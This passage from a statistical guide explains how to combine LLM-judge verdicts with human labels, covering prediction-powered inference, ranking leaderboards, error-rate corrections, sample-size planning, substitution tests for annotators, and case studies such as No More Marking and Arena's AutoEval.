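where the sum runs over the n labelled pairs. Suppose the model favours the assisted proposal in 62% of all the pairs, as it does in the labelled ones. On the labelled pairs, the experts alone favour the assisted proposal 30 times and the model alone does so 66 times. The correction is (30 − 66)/300, or −12 percentage points, and the estimate is 50%.

This equals the experts' average only because the labelled pairs are typical. If the model favoured the assisted proposal in 59% of all pairs, the labelled pairs would probably contain too many strong assisted proposals, and the estimate would be 47%.

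When the labelled pairs are a random sample, the correction equals, on average, the difference between the experts and the model over all pairs, so the model's bias cancels out however large it is. If some pairs were more likely to be selected than others, each difference needs the inverse-probability weight described earlier.

The corrected estimate is unbiased, but it is slightly less precise than an estimate from the experts' labels alone. M covers every pair, so all the sampling error comes from the correction. The differences are −1 on 66 pairs, 1 on 30 and 0 on 204, so their variance is 96/300 − 0.12², or 0.306. The standard error is √(0.306/300), or 3.2 points, compared with √(0.25/300), or 2.9 points, for the experts' labels alone. Adding thousands of model verdicts reduced precision because the model and the experts disagree too often.

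### Tuning the correction

The remedy is to count each model verdict as only a fraction λ of a verdict:

λM + (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ − λmᵢ)

A λ of 1 gives the previous formula, and a λ of 0 ignores the model. The estimate is unbiased for any λ set in advance, because the formula adds λ times the model's average and, on average, subtracts the same amount. Its variance is

[Var(h) − 2λ Cov(h, m) + λ² Var(m)] / n

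This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(h, m)/Var(m), where it equals Var(h) × (1 − ρ²)/n. Here ρ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the human ones. With abundant model verdicts, n human labels therefore give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone.

The model and the experts both rank the assisted proposal higher in 120 of the 300 pairs, so the covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.62, or 0.09. The variance of the model's verdicts is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236. The best λ is therefore 0.38, and ρ is 0.37. The standard error falls to 2.7 points, which would take about 348 expert labels to achieve without the model.

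This doesn't require a huge number of model verdicts. With verdicts on just 3,000 other pairs, the labels would still be worth 343. A bigger concern is that the funder has to estimate λ from the same labels it uses for the correction, which introduces a small bias. This bias matters more with 30 labels than with 300.

The next table gives the value of 300 labels when the model and the experts each favour the assisted proposal half the time. In that case, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

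| Agreement | ρ | Worth without tuning | Worth with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 250 | 357 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 375 | 469 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 500 | 588 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 750 | 833 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 1,500 | 1,579 |

Without tuning, the model's verdicts help only if agreement exceeds 75%. The human ceiling also limits the gain. If the ceiling is between 82% and 90%, as in the earlier example, 300 labels combined with even a perfect ranker's verdicts would be only as informative as about 510 to 830 labels alone.

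### Applying the correction to proposals

The corrected win rate describes a group of proposals, so the funder still has to decide which ones to move. The funder could lower the strength of every assisted proposal by the same amount until they win 50% of their comparisons with unassisted ones. The right amount is uncertain because the 95% interval for the experts' rate is about 45% to 55%.

Deducting the same number of points from every assisted proposal also works only if the model overrates them all equally. In the earlier breakdown by length, the model's only bias was towards longer proposals. A deduction for AI assistance would penalise short assisted proposals, which the model already underrates, and leave long unassisted ones too high, so the funder should correct for length instead.

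Correcting each proposal separately would require estimating 400 win rates, but with 300 comparisons, each proposal would appear only 1.5 times on average. Item-by-item correction is practical only for short lists, such as a leaderboard of chatbots.

### From win rates to rank sets

Chatzi and colleagues designed *Prediction-Powered Ranking* for such lists. It uses tuned PPI to estimate each chatbot's win rate, the chance that people prefer its answer to one from another chatbot picked at random. It then gives each chatbot a *rank set*, the range of positions it could plausibly hold.

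The method first builds a confidence region, which is like a confidence interval but covers all the win rates together. With two chatbots, the region is an ellipse on a graph with one win rate on each axis. If the ellipse lies entirely on one side of the line where the two win rates are equal, the data clearly favour one chatbot. With more chatbots, the method makes the same check for every pair.

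A chatbot's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of chatbots that are clearly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of chatbots minus the number that are clearly worse. Suppose four chatbots have these corrected win rates, and a gap must exceed 10 points to be clear:

| Chatbot | Win rate | Clearly better | Clearly worse | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | none | C, D | 1–2 |
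| B | 55% | none | D | 1–3 |
| C | 52% | A | D | 2–3 |
| D | 29% | A, B, C | none | 4 |

With a 95% confidence region and enough human comparisons, there is at least a 95% chance that every rank set contains the true rank. This holds for any judge, but only if the comparisons are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If one company's supporters flood the site with votes for its chatbot, the rank sets will reflect those votes.

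For all comparisons among 12 chatbots to be correct at once with 95% confidence, one chatbot can be ranked above another only if their win rates differ by more than about 4.6 standard errors. The threshold for a single comparison chosen in advance is 1.96.

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 6,336 battles and gave the method a judge's verdict on all of them and the human votes on 990. They compared the results with a baseline ranking computed from all 6,336 human votes. When the method used only GPT-4's verdicts, the rank sets were narrow, but the most likely position differed from the baseline's for seven of the 12 chatbots, including the top two. Adding the 990 human votes reduced the number of mismatches to three.

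With GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the method also balanced narrow rank sets and agreement with the baseline better than the 990 votes alone did, but not with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The true ranks are unknown, so the experiment couldn't check the 95% guarantee directly. The baseline also includes the 990 votes, which makes any method that uses them look somewhat better.

### Uneven voting and new chatbots

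Leaderboards rarely collect votes evenly across pairs. They may show new chatbots more often or concentrate on closely matched pairs, and these choices depend on earlier votes. If people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the pairs shown most often have the most influence on the fitted strengths. A different way of choosing pairs could then produce a different ranking, even with unlimited votes.

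Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, correct for this by giving the votes inverse-probability weights. Their method, PP-Rank, also tunes λ separately for each pair of chatbots, so it can rely on the judge where its verdicts track human votes and give it almost no weight elsewhere. PP-Rank can certify that a chatbot belongs in the top k if its worst possible rank is k or better.

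The method can also detect smaller gaps between models than Prediction-Powered Ranking can, because it sets its threshold from the pairwise differences instead of from an ellipsoid. For 12 chatbots with equally precise, independent estimates, the threshold is about 3.3 standard errors instead of 4.6, so detecting a given gap takes about half as many comparisons.

Real leaderboards could benefit from the extra precision. Sargent and colleagues cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the top model's rank set ran from 1 to 29. In their tests on real prompts and answers, PP-Rank produced narrower intervals and certified more rankings than human votes alone. On fully simulated data, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision, because the platform could show expensive pairs less often.

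The sampling method can't stop showing a pair to human voters altogether. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of showing a pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved method can estimate that pair's human win rate at the usual speed, where quadrupling the total number of votes halves the error. This holds even with a fixed judge, because human votes are noisy and no judge can predict every one.

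A newly released chatbot may have no human votes at all, and then PPI has nothing to correct with. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, instead learn each judge's habits from older chatbots that have both kinds of verdict. In their model, the log-odds that a judge prefers the new chatbot n to an old chatbot j are

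c × (θₙ − θⱼ) + h

where θ is strength in human judgments, c is the judge's sensitivity to differences in strength, and h is its bias from features such as length and formatting. On Chatbot Arena, the method had a lower average error than the alternatives they tested, both in the new chatbot's score and in its position.

This approach depends on the judge treating the new chatbot as it treated the old ones. If the judge favours the new chatbot for a reason that the recorded features don't capture, such as a shared developer, the method will count that bias as quality. Prediction-powered inference would correct this bias, but only after people had voted on the new chatbot.

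More judge verdicts also can't determine the scale of the human strengths. Doubling every strength and halving c leaves the judge's verdicts unchanged, so only human votes can distinguish the two cases. This matters less for a ranking than for the scores, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order.

### Measures computed for each query

In search engine evaluation, people label single documents as relevant or not, but the usual measures describe a query's whole list of results. Precision@4, for example, is the share of the top four results that are relevant. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapts PPI to such measures.

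The judge gives each document a probability of being relevant, and PRECISE uses these probabilities to calculate the expected Precision@4 for a query. Precision@4 depends only on the top four results, so PRECISE needs to consider only 2⁴, or 16, combinations of relevant and irrelevant documents. Considering every combination in a collection of millions of products would be impossible. PRECISE multiplies the precision of each of the 16 combinations by its probability and adds the results.

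Expected precision can be calculated even more simply, as the average of the documents' relevance probabilities. If the probabilities for four results are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected precision is 0.60. If an expert marks two of the four as relevant, the human precision is 0.50 and the query contributes a difference of −0.10 to the correction. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, warns that the method treats documents' relevance as independent. This limitation is less serious here because an average of probabilities doesn't depend on that assumption. It would matter for a measure such as the chance that at least one of the four results is relevant.

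Divekar and Majumder tested PRECISE on ESCI, a public collection of Amazon shopping searches. With 30 labelled queries, the standard error of Precision@4 was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 labelled queries would give on their own. Claude 3 Haiku's judgments reduced it to 3.86 and cost $79, compared with $946 for Sonnet's.

The evidence for the size of this gain is weak. Another table in the paper lists a standard error of 4.45 for the same judge and the same 60,000 queries, which is no better than human labels alone. It lists a lower error, 3.45, for only 300 queries, although more verdicts should not make a well-tuned estimate less precise. The published distributions come from 50 repeated samples, so each standard error is uncertain by about 10%. Divekar and Majumder also calibrated the judge on the same labelled queries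 they used for the correction, so the estimate is only approximately unbiased.

They then used PRECISE to choose between versions of a shopping search in India, where many customers mix Hindi and English. One version translated queries and fixed typing errors. A second also kept Indian clothing terms such as "kurti" untranslated. The team labelled 100 queries in two hours and had the judge assess another 8,400. They picked the first version, which raised daily sales by 4.07% in a live test, compared with 1.74% for the second.

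The 100 human labels alone would have led to the same choice. Under the strict definition of relevance, they put the first version ahead on the top one, two and four results. In the corrected estimates, the first version led only on the top four, by 0.9 points, and the second version led slightly on the top one and two. The live test therefore supports the choice of version, but it isn't evidence that adding the judge improved the decision.

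### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older approach estimates how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, then uses those rates to correct estimates based on its verdicts. The best-known method of this kind is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from medicine, where it corrects for test errors when estimating how common a disease is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) contrasts such methods with PPI, which doesn't model the judge's errors.

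Let q₁ be the judge's *sensitivity*, the chance that it favours the assisted proposal when the expert does, and q₀ its *specificity*, the chance that it favours the unassisted proposal when the expert does. If experts favour the assisted proposal at a rate θ, the judge will favour it at a rate

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the funder's 300 pairs, the model agrees with 120 of the experts' 150 choices for assisted proposals and 84 of their 150 choices for unassisted ones. This gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.56, so θ = (0.62 + 0.56 − 1)/0.36 = 50%, the same as before.

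The standard error, however, is about 7.2 points, compared with 2.7 for tuned PPI. The estimator divides by 0.36, which multiplies any error in the numerator by almost three. It also uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and ignores the direct evidence they provide about how often experts favour assisted proposals. The funder would get the same precision by averaging about 48 expert labels without the model's verdicts.

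In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this problem is general. When an imperfect judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and does better than guessing, even untuned PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Tuned PPI is as precise as any standard method can be without further assumptions.

They also compared the methods on real votes for three pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes as labels and GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate had these average widths:

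| Method | Width, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | 27 to 30 |
| Untuned PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that wide is almost useless for telling which chatbot people prefer. But the test doesn't show that the judges' verdicts helped, because Chen and colleagues didn't include an estimate from human labels alone. A plain average of the 41 to 49 labels in each test would have had a 90% interval about 23 to 26 percentage points wide. The judges' verdicts correlated at most about 0.5 with the votes, so they couldn't have added much.

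Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over PPI, which needs labels from a random sample of the pairs under study. Rogan–Gladen can use error rates measured elsewhere, such as on last year's applications, if those rates haven't changed. That assumption is risky, since GPT-4o mini's estimated specificity ranged from 0.44 to 0.74 across the three pairs of chatbots, although some of that range is noise from the small samples.

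### The factor-of-two limit

The number of human labels that PPI saves depends on the judge, and judges are least reliable on systems that are better than they are. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an auditor uses its answers to grade other systems. A perfect system disagrees with the judge on the 20% that the judge got wrong, so it scores 80%. A weaker system that makes half of the judge's mistakes, and no others, scores 90%, so the judge wrongly ranks it above the perfect system.

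Human labels can correct this, but *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can save at most half of them. When verdicts are yes or no, no unbiased method can beat tuned PPI unless it models how the verdicts depend on the particular question. Without such modeling, n labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone. If the judge is no more accurate than the system, ρ² is at most one half, so the n labels are worth at most 2n.

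A simplified version of the proof assumes that b, the share of the system's answers that are truly right, is at least one half. The judge marks each answer right or wrong, does no worse than a coin flip, and is wrong on at least a share 1 − b of the answers.

1. Replace each verdict with r, the share of answers with that verdict that are truly right. For example, r might be 0.95 for answers marked right and 0.60 for those marked wrong. There are still only two values, so the strength of the correlation doesn't change.

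2. The true results have a variance of b(1 − b). The part that the verdicts leave unexplained is the average of r(1 − r), so 1 − ρ² is that average divided by b(1 − b).

3. The larger of r and 1 − r is at least one half, so r(1 − r) is at least half of the smaller one. The smaller one is the error rate of the best guess about answers with that verdict. The average of r(1 − r) is therefore at least half the error rate of the best guessing rule based on the verdicts.

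4. No such rule has an error rate below 1 − b. Accepting the judge's verdicts gives at least that many errors by assumption, and calling every answer right gives exactly that many. Reversing the verdicts or calling every answer wrong does no better.

Putting these together,

1 − ρ² ≥ ½(1 − b) / (b(1 − b)) = 1/(2b)

The human labels are therefore equivalent to at most 2b times as many labels, where b is the fraction of the time the system is right. This limit is 1.6 times for a system that is right 80% of the time, and it approaches 2 only for a nearly perfect system.

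High agreement doesn't guarantee even that much. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and the judge marks a random 90% of its answers right. The judge agrees with the truth on 82% of the answers and gives the correct average score, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in labels on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, a model judge less than doubled the effective number of labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with expert votes, GPT-4 as the judge came close to doubling it for some chatbots but never did. These models are old, but the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the system it evaluates, so it also applies to newer judges when they evaluate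 systems as good as themselves.

### When a stronger judge saves more

The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system. If it makes ε times as many, where ε < 1, the same argument gives a limit of 2b/ε, which is at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could therefore make each label worth up to four. To save 90% of the labels, a judge would have to make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the system. These are upper limits, and the actual saving depends on ρ.

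A judge can mark answers more accurately than the system produces them, even if the judge is no more capable overall. For instance, checking a filled-in sudoku is much easier than solving one. A developer may also have enough data to train a specialised judge. And many organisations need to evaluate cheap, weaker models, for which a leading model may be a strong enough judge.

Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helps a little. When Llama 3.1 405B did this on MMLU, it slightly more than doubled the value of labels for Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy was about five points lower. Dorner and colleagues prove that tuned PPI still can't more than double the value of labels for systems as good as the judge.

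A judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some subjects, so an auditor could apply PPI to each subject separately. Even when Claude, a stronger judge, evaluated GPT-4's answers, PPI more than doubled the effective number of labels in only six of 57 MMLU subjects.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to the funder's comparison of assisted and unassisted proposals, because the model agrees with the experts on 68% of pairs, which is more than b, the 50% rate at which experts favour assisted proposals. The model disagrees with the experts on 32% of pairs, 0.64 times the 50% on which they favour unassisted proposals, so the more general limit is 2 × 0.5/0.64, or about 1.6. The actual value of a label is only 1.16, because the correlation between the model and the experts is just 0.37.

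## How much human checking is enough

Even with help from the model's verdicts, what the funder can conclude depends mostly on how many comparisons its experts make. With 300, it can estimate the model's error rate to within about four percentage points, but it needs more than twice as many to show that the model agrees with the experts almost as well as they agree with one another.

### Estimating an error rate

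To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

random pairs. If the model is wrong on about 16% of pairs, a margin of 5 points takes 206 pairs and a margin of 3 points takes 574. Halving the margin always takes four times as many pairs. The formula needs a guess at p, and the safest guess is 50%, which gives the largest sample (385 pairs for a margin of 5 points). It also treats the pairs as independent, so the funder should allow for some extra pairs if many of them share a proposal.

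Model verdicts can reduce these numbers, but by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. The funder would save much less, because in the earlier example with two judges, their disagreements explain only about 11% of the variation in errors (ρ² = 0.11). Under the planning formula in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, the funder would need about 515 pairs instead of 574. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends improving the judge or ignoring its verdicts when ρ² is below 0.2.

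The same guide recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, chosen at random and kept separate from any data used to tune the judge. Thirty is a bare minimum, because with 30 pairs and an error rate of 16%, the margin of error is plus or minus 13 percentage points.

### Showing that a model is nearly as good as an expert

Suppose two experts agree on 82% of pairs, and the funder wants to show that the model agrees with an expert about as often. A common mistake is to test for a difference between the two rates, find none and conclude that they are equal. With 30 pairs in each group, if the model agreed with experts only 72% of the time, the test would miss the difference about 85% of the time.

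A *non-inferiority test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the model is worse by more than some margin, and requires evidence against it. An *equivalence test* also requires evidence that the model isn't better by more than the margin. A non-inferiority test is usually the right choice when the model will replace people, because it isn't a problem if the model agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other.

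With a margin δ and separate groups of pairs for the two agreement rates, each group needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

pairs. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a model that is worse by the full margin to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a model that is truly equal an 80% chance of passing. For p = 0.82 and δ = 0.05, n is 730. The pairs in the human group need two experts each, so the total is 2,190 expert comparisons.

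The funder can cut this by more than two thirds by using the same pairs to measure the model's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other. Two experts compare the items in each pair. The auditor scores the pair by taking the model's average agreement with the two experts and subtracting 1 if the experts agree with each other. The score is 0 when all three agree, −1 when the model disagrees with both experts, and ½ when the experts split. If both agreement rates are 82%, the score's variance is 0.135, and the test needs 2.487² × 0.135 / 0.05² = 334 pairs, or 668 expert comparisons.

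That is still too many for the funder. With 150 pairs read twice, the funder could expect to show only that the model is at most 7.5 points worse. The number of pairs needed also changes quickly if the model is not exactly as good as an expert. A model that agreed with experts 85% of the time would need about 100 pairs to pass with the 5-point margin, and one that agreed 80% of the time would need about 1,060.

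Passing would not make the model right as often as it could be, since the human ceiling can be well above 82%.

### Errors too rare to find

A gross error is a pair in which the expert considers the lower-ranked proposal far stronger. If experts check 300 random pairs and find no gross errors, the funder can claim only that the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 pairs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The *rule of three* gives the general upper limit as roughly 3/n after n checks with no errors.

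A superb proposal that the model ranks near the bottom appears in only 40 of the 14,400 pairs that compare a funded proposal with a rejected one, once with each funded proposal. Three such proposals would account for 120 pairs, which is less than 1% of the total, so 300 clean checks can't rule them out. The funder can look for them more efficiently by having experts read the rejected proposals instead of checking pairs.

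### Checking the rejected proposals

Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. Software picks out the likely ones, and reviewers read only a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the software missed. The share that turns out to be relevant is called *elusion*.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give exact limits for this kind of check. Let N be the number of rejected items, m the number wrongly rejected and n the number that people read. The chance that none of the wrongly rejected items is in the sample is

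(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … (m factors in all)

The upper limit is the largest m for which this is at least 5%. For the funder's 360 rejected proposals, the limits are:

| Rejected proposals read, all rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected proposals still possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9 |
| 190 | 3 |
| 280 | 1 |
| 343 | 0 |

If the experts find one wrongly rejected proposal among the first 100, the limit rises from 9 to 14.

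Nine proposals are only 2.5% of the rejected ones, but they equal more than a fifth of the 40 grants. Legal reviewers can make the same mistake on a larger scale. If they have found 10,000 relevant documents and left a million unread, an elusion rate of 1% means they missed another 10,000, half of all the relevant documents.

A fixed sample size can leave a wide margin of error in the number of relevant documents missed. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the legal field on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion (the share of unread documents that are relevant) to within 2 percentage points. For a million unread documents, 2 points is 20,000 documents. The margin is narrower when elusion is low, but at 1% elusion it is still about 0.4 points, or 4,000 documents.

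Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from accepted items can't put any useful limit on the number of good items among the rejected ones. However strong the 40 funded proposals are, all 360 others could also deserve funding. They also prove a minimum amount of reading that applies however the proposals to read are chosen. To rule out ten or more wrongly rejected proposals, any method that reliably passes a ranking with no such errors must read at least about 34 of the 360 on average. A simple random sample needs about 93.

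These limits assume that the experts recognise every wrongly rejected proposal they read. If they overlook one in five, there could still be as many as 11 wrongly rejected proposals after 100 checks that find none. The experts also shouldn't know which proposals the model rejected. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) compares reviewers who know or can guess the earlier decision to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Nobody can put a limit on the error in a sample checked by such reviewers. The funder should therefore mix some funded proposals in with the rejected ones the experts read.

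Reading one proposal takes about half as long as comparing two, so the funder could have an expert read all 360 rejected proposals in the time it would take to make 180 comparisons. That would leave enough time for another 120 comparisons, which could go to other checks. For a list this short, reading every rejected proposal is probably the best protection against serious mistakes.

### The alternative annotator test

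Many auditors want a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can take a person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this. It needs at least three annotators, who usually have to label 50 to 100 of the same items. Three experts who each read the same 100 pairs would use the funder's whole budget. The test would then work like this:

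1. Leave out one expert. On each pair, count how many of the other two agree with the model and how many agree with the expert who was left out.
2. Find the share of pairs on which the model does at least as well as that expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the expert's share, because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
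4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than the expert's reduced share. If it is, the model beats that expert.
5. Repeat for each expert and correct for running several tests. The recommended Benjamini–Yekutieli correction limits the expected share of false wins to 5%.
6. Pass the model if it beats at least half of the experts.

Suppose the model does better than the first expert on 12 pairs, worse on 16 and equally well on 72. The model then does at least as well as the expert on 84% of pairs, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 88%. With an allowance of 20 points, the model's share needs to exceed 68%, and it does (p = 0.002). If the p-values for the other two experts are 0.012 and 0.04, the corrected thresholds are 0.009 for the smallest of the three p-values, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. The two smaller p-values fall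 below their thresholds, so the model beats two of the three experts and passes. With an allowance of 10 points, it would not have beaten the first expert (p = 0.13).

The allowance matters more than it seems to. If each expert gives the consensus answer with probability q and the model does so with probability a, all independently, then the expert's share exceeds the model's by

(q − a) × (2q − 1)

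With q = 0.90, this reaches 0.2 only when a falls to 0.65. Given enough pairs, a model that is right 70% of the time would therefore pass as a substitute for experts who are right 90% of the time. Even with 100 pairs, a model that is right 80% of the time, making twice as many mistakes as an expert, would beat any one expert in about 70% of tests.

The test is even easier to pass when the experts are weak. If q is only 0.70, so that two experts agree on 58% of pairs, a coin flip would beat a given expert in about 80% of tests with 170 pairs. Calderon and colleagues warn about weak annotators and recommend a smaller allowance when agreement is low. The funder could use an allowance of 0.05, which would let a model that is right about 84% of the time pass against experts with a q of 0.90. The funder would then need more than 100 pairs for a good model to pass reliably.

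The test has another weakness when the judge gives scores. On one criterion in a collection of news summaries, most annotators gave 89% of the summaries a 5 out of 5. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass on that criterion, although it couldn't rank anything. They suggest giving more weight to the rare scores and, for rankings, converting each annotator's and the model's scores to ranks before running the test.

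### A version without shared annotators

Few projects have the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares panels instead of individuals. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one of them with the model's. It then compares agreement in the mixed panels with agreement in the all-human ones. The model passes if its labels increase disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. For example, if the human panels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, the mixed panels' alpha must stay above 0.56.

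Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt and 95 passed with the best of several prompts. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 to pass. In one image dataset with known right answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people. Eight of those nine passed, compared with none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

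Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. Every model passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when judging persuasiveness. For persuasiveness, alpha was 0.31 among people and between 0.01 and 0.18 when a model replaced one of them. Judging research proposals is probably more like judging persuasiveness than judging sentiment.

Testing many prompts and keeping one that passes also exaggerates how easily a model can replace people. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applies the original test to 103 criteria for marking students' answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of the criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 attempts passed overall. With more than 50 attempts per criterion, some probably passed by chance. A funder that picks its prompt this way should repeat the test on new pairs.

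### How a biased model can pass

Both tests average over all the items, so a model can pass even if it misranks one group of them. If 45 of the 400 proposals are AI-assisted, about 20% of random pairs compare an assisted proposal with an unassisted one. A model could always pick the assisted proposal in those pairs and be as accurate as an expert on the rest.

If the two kinds of proposal are equally good, the model is right on half of the mixed pairs. Overall, the expert's share is about 6 points higher than the model's, far less than the 20-point allowance. With 100 pairs, the model would beat a given expert more than 80% of the time. Yet its ranking would put all 45 assisted proposals at the top, so they would receive all 40 grants.

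The test for a lean described earlier would easily catch this model. Among 100 random pairs, about 20 are mixed. On about ten of those, the model would rank the assisted proposal higher and the experts would rank the other one higher. The opposite disagreement would not occur. A 10–0 split has a p-value of 0.002.

A milder lean takes more pairs to detect. When the model and the experts disagree on 32% of mixed pairs, the funder needs about 170 mixed pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point lean. To show that there is no large lean, the funder needs an equivalence test, because a lean in either direction would be unfair. Ruling out a lean of more than 10 points takes about 275 mixed pairs, and ruling out one of more than 5 points takes about 1,100.

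A model's ratings can also match one group's better than another's. Omar and colleagues tested this on chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the panels came from all the annotators. When they repeated the test within each of 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx annotators. A failure may only mean that the evidence was too weak, and some failures are likely with 13 groups. Still, a company that relied on the pooled result would not have known to investigate these failures.

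### No More Marking: 10% human judgments

No More Marking, whose teachers compare essays in pairs, now recommends that schools leave 90% of the comparisons to AI. People make the remaining 10% as a check. This ensures that a person sees each piece of writing twice, according to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*

No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports the results of an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils at 177 secondary schools in the UK. Teachers made 133,983 comparisons, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. The company describes this as similar to the usual agreement between teachers, which it put at about 85% in its other article. The disagreements were mostly small on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700:

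| Size of disagreement | Share of the 22,913 disagreements |
|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 50% |
| 45 points or less | 90% |
| 67 points or less | 97% |
| More than 80 points | 1.4% (324 cases) |

The 324 largest disagreements make up 0.24% of all the teachers' comparisons. The teachers made so many comparisons that the margin of error on the 83% is only about 0.2 points, and more would barely make that figure more precise. The remaining doubts are about what the company measured.

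The size of a disagreement is presumably the difference between the two pieces' final scores. At schools that followed the advice, those scores come mostly from the AI's judgments. If the AI overrates a certain style, the final scores for pieces in that style will be too high, and a teacher who disagrees will seem to be mistaken.

No More Marking also says that in nearly 200,000 pieces of writing, human error caused all of the really big disagreements. Many involved messy handwriting, which put teachers off but which the AI could transcribe. That is plausible, but the company made these judgments itself. Neither article describes a blind review by independent teachers, or a re-check of pairs on which the AI and the teacher agreed, where any shared mistakes would be.

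Two human comparisons also provide little evidence about an individual pupil, because a piece that teachers would prefer half the time will lose both comparisons a quarter of the time. The human judgments can therefore show that the system works on average, but not whether a particular pupil's score is fair.

In these articles, the company doesn't report agreement rates for different groups of pupils, such as those who speak English as a second language. It could do so at no extra cost if schools told it which pupils belong to each group. A group that appears in only 2% of the comparisons would still have about 2,700, enough to measure agreement to within 1.4 percentage points. One reader asked whether pupils could fool the AI with hidden instructions or stock phrases, but the published comments include no answer.

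### Arena: rankings before the votes arrive

Before enough people have voted on a new chatbot, Arena ranks it with AutoEval, a system that relies on a reward model trained on millions of human votes. AutoEval takes real prompts from users, has the new chatbot answer them, and predicts how people would vote between its answers and those of other chatbots. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" on the leaderboard and updates it once enough human votes come in.

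To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score chatbots released later. The rank correlation with the scores from human votes was above 0.98. Arena also compared more than 40 chatbots in pairs:

| Gap between the two chatbots' human scores | AutoEval picks the better one |
|---|---|
| More than 15 points | 100% of the time |
| More than 10 points | more than 90% of the time |
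| Less than 5 points | human votes can't separate the two |

These gaps are tiny. On Arena's scale, a chatbot with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4% of the time, and distinguishing that from an even match would take about 4,600 direct votes. If the figures are right, AutoEval can replace thousands of votes for each new chatbot. Testing on later releases is also much more convincing than testing on chatbots the reward model had already seen.

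But a correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out a systematic bias. Suppose chatbots' true scores have a standard deviation of 50 points and AutoEval gives a fifth of them, all from one company, an extra 15 points. The ordinary correlation would still be 0.99. Arena could test for this bias by comparing AutoEval's errors across companies, as Han and Kim did for their judges. The correlation also depends on how widely the chatbots differ in quality, and Arena doesn't report the correlation for the top ten alone.

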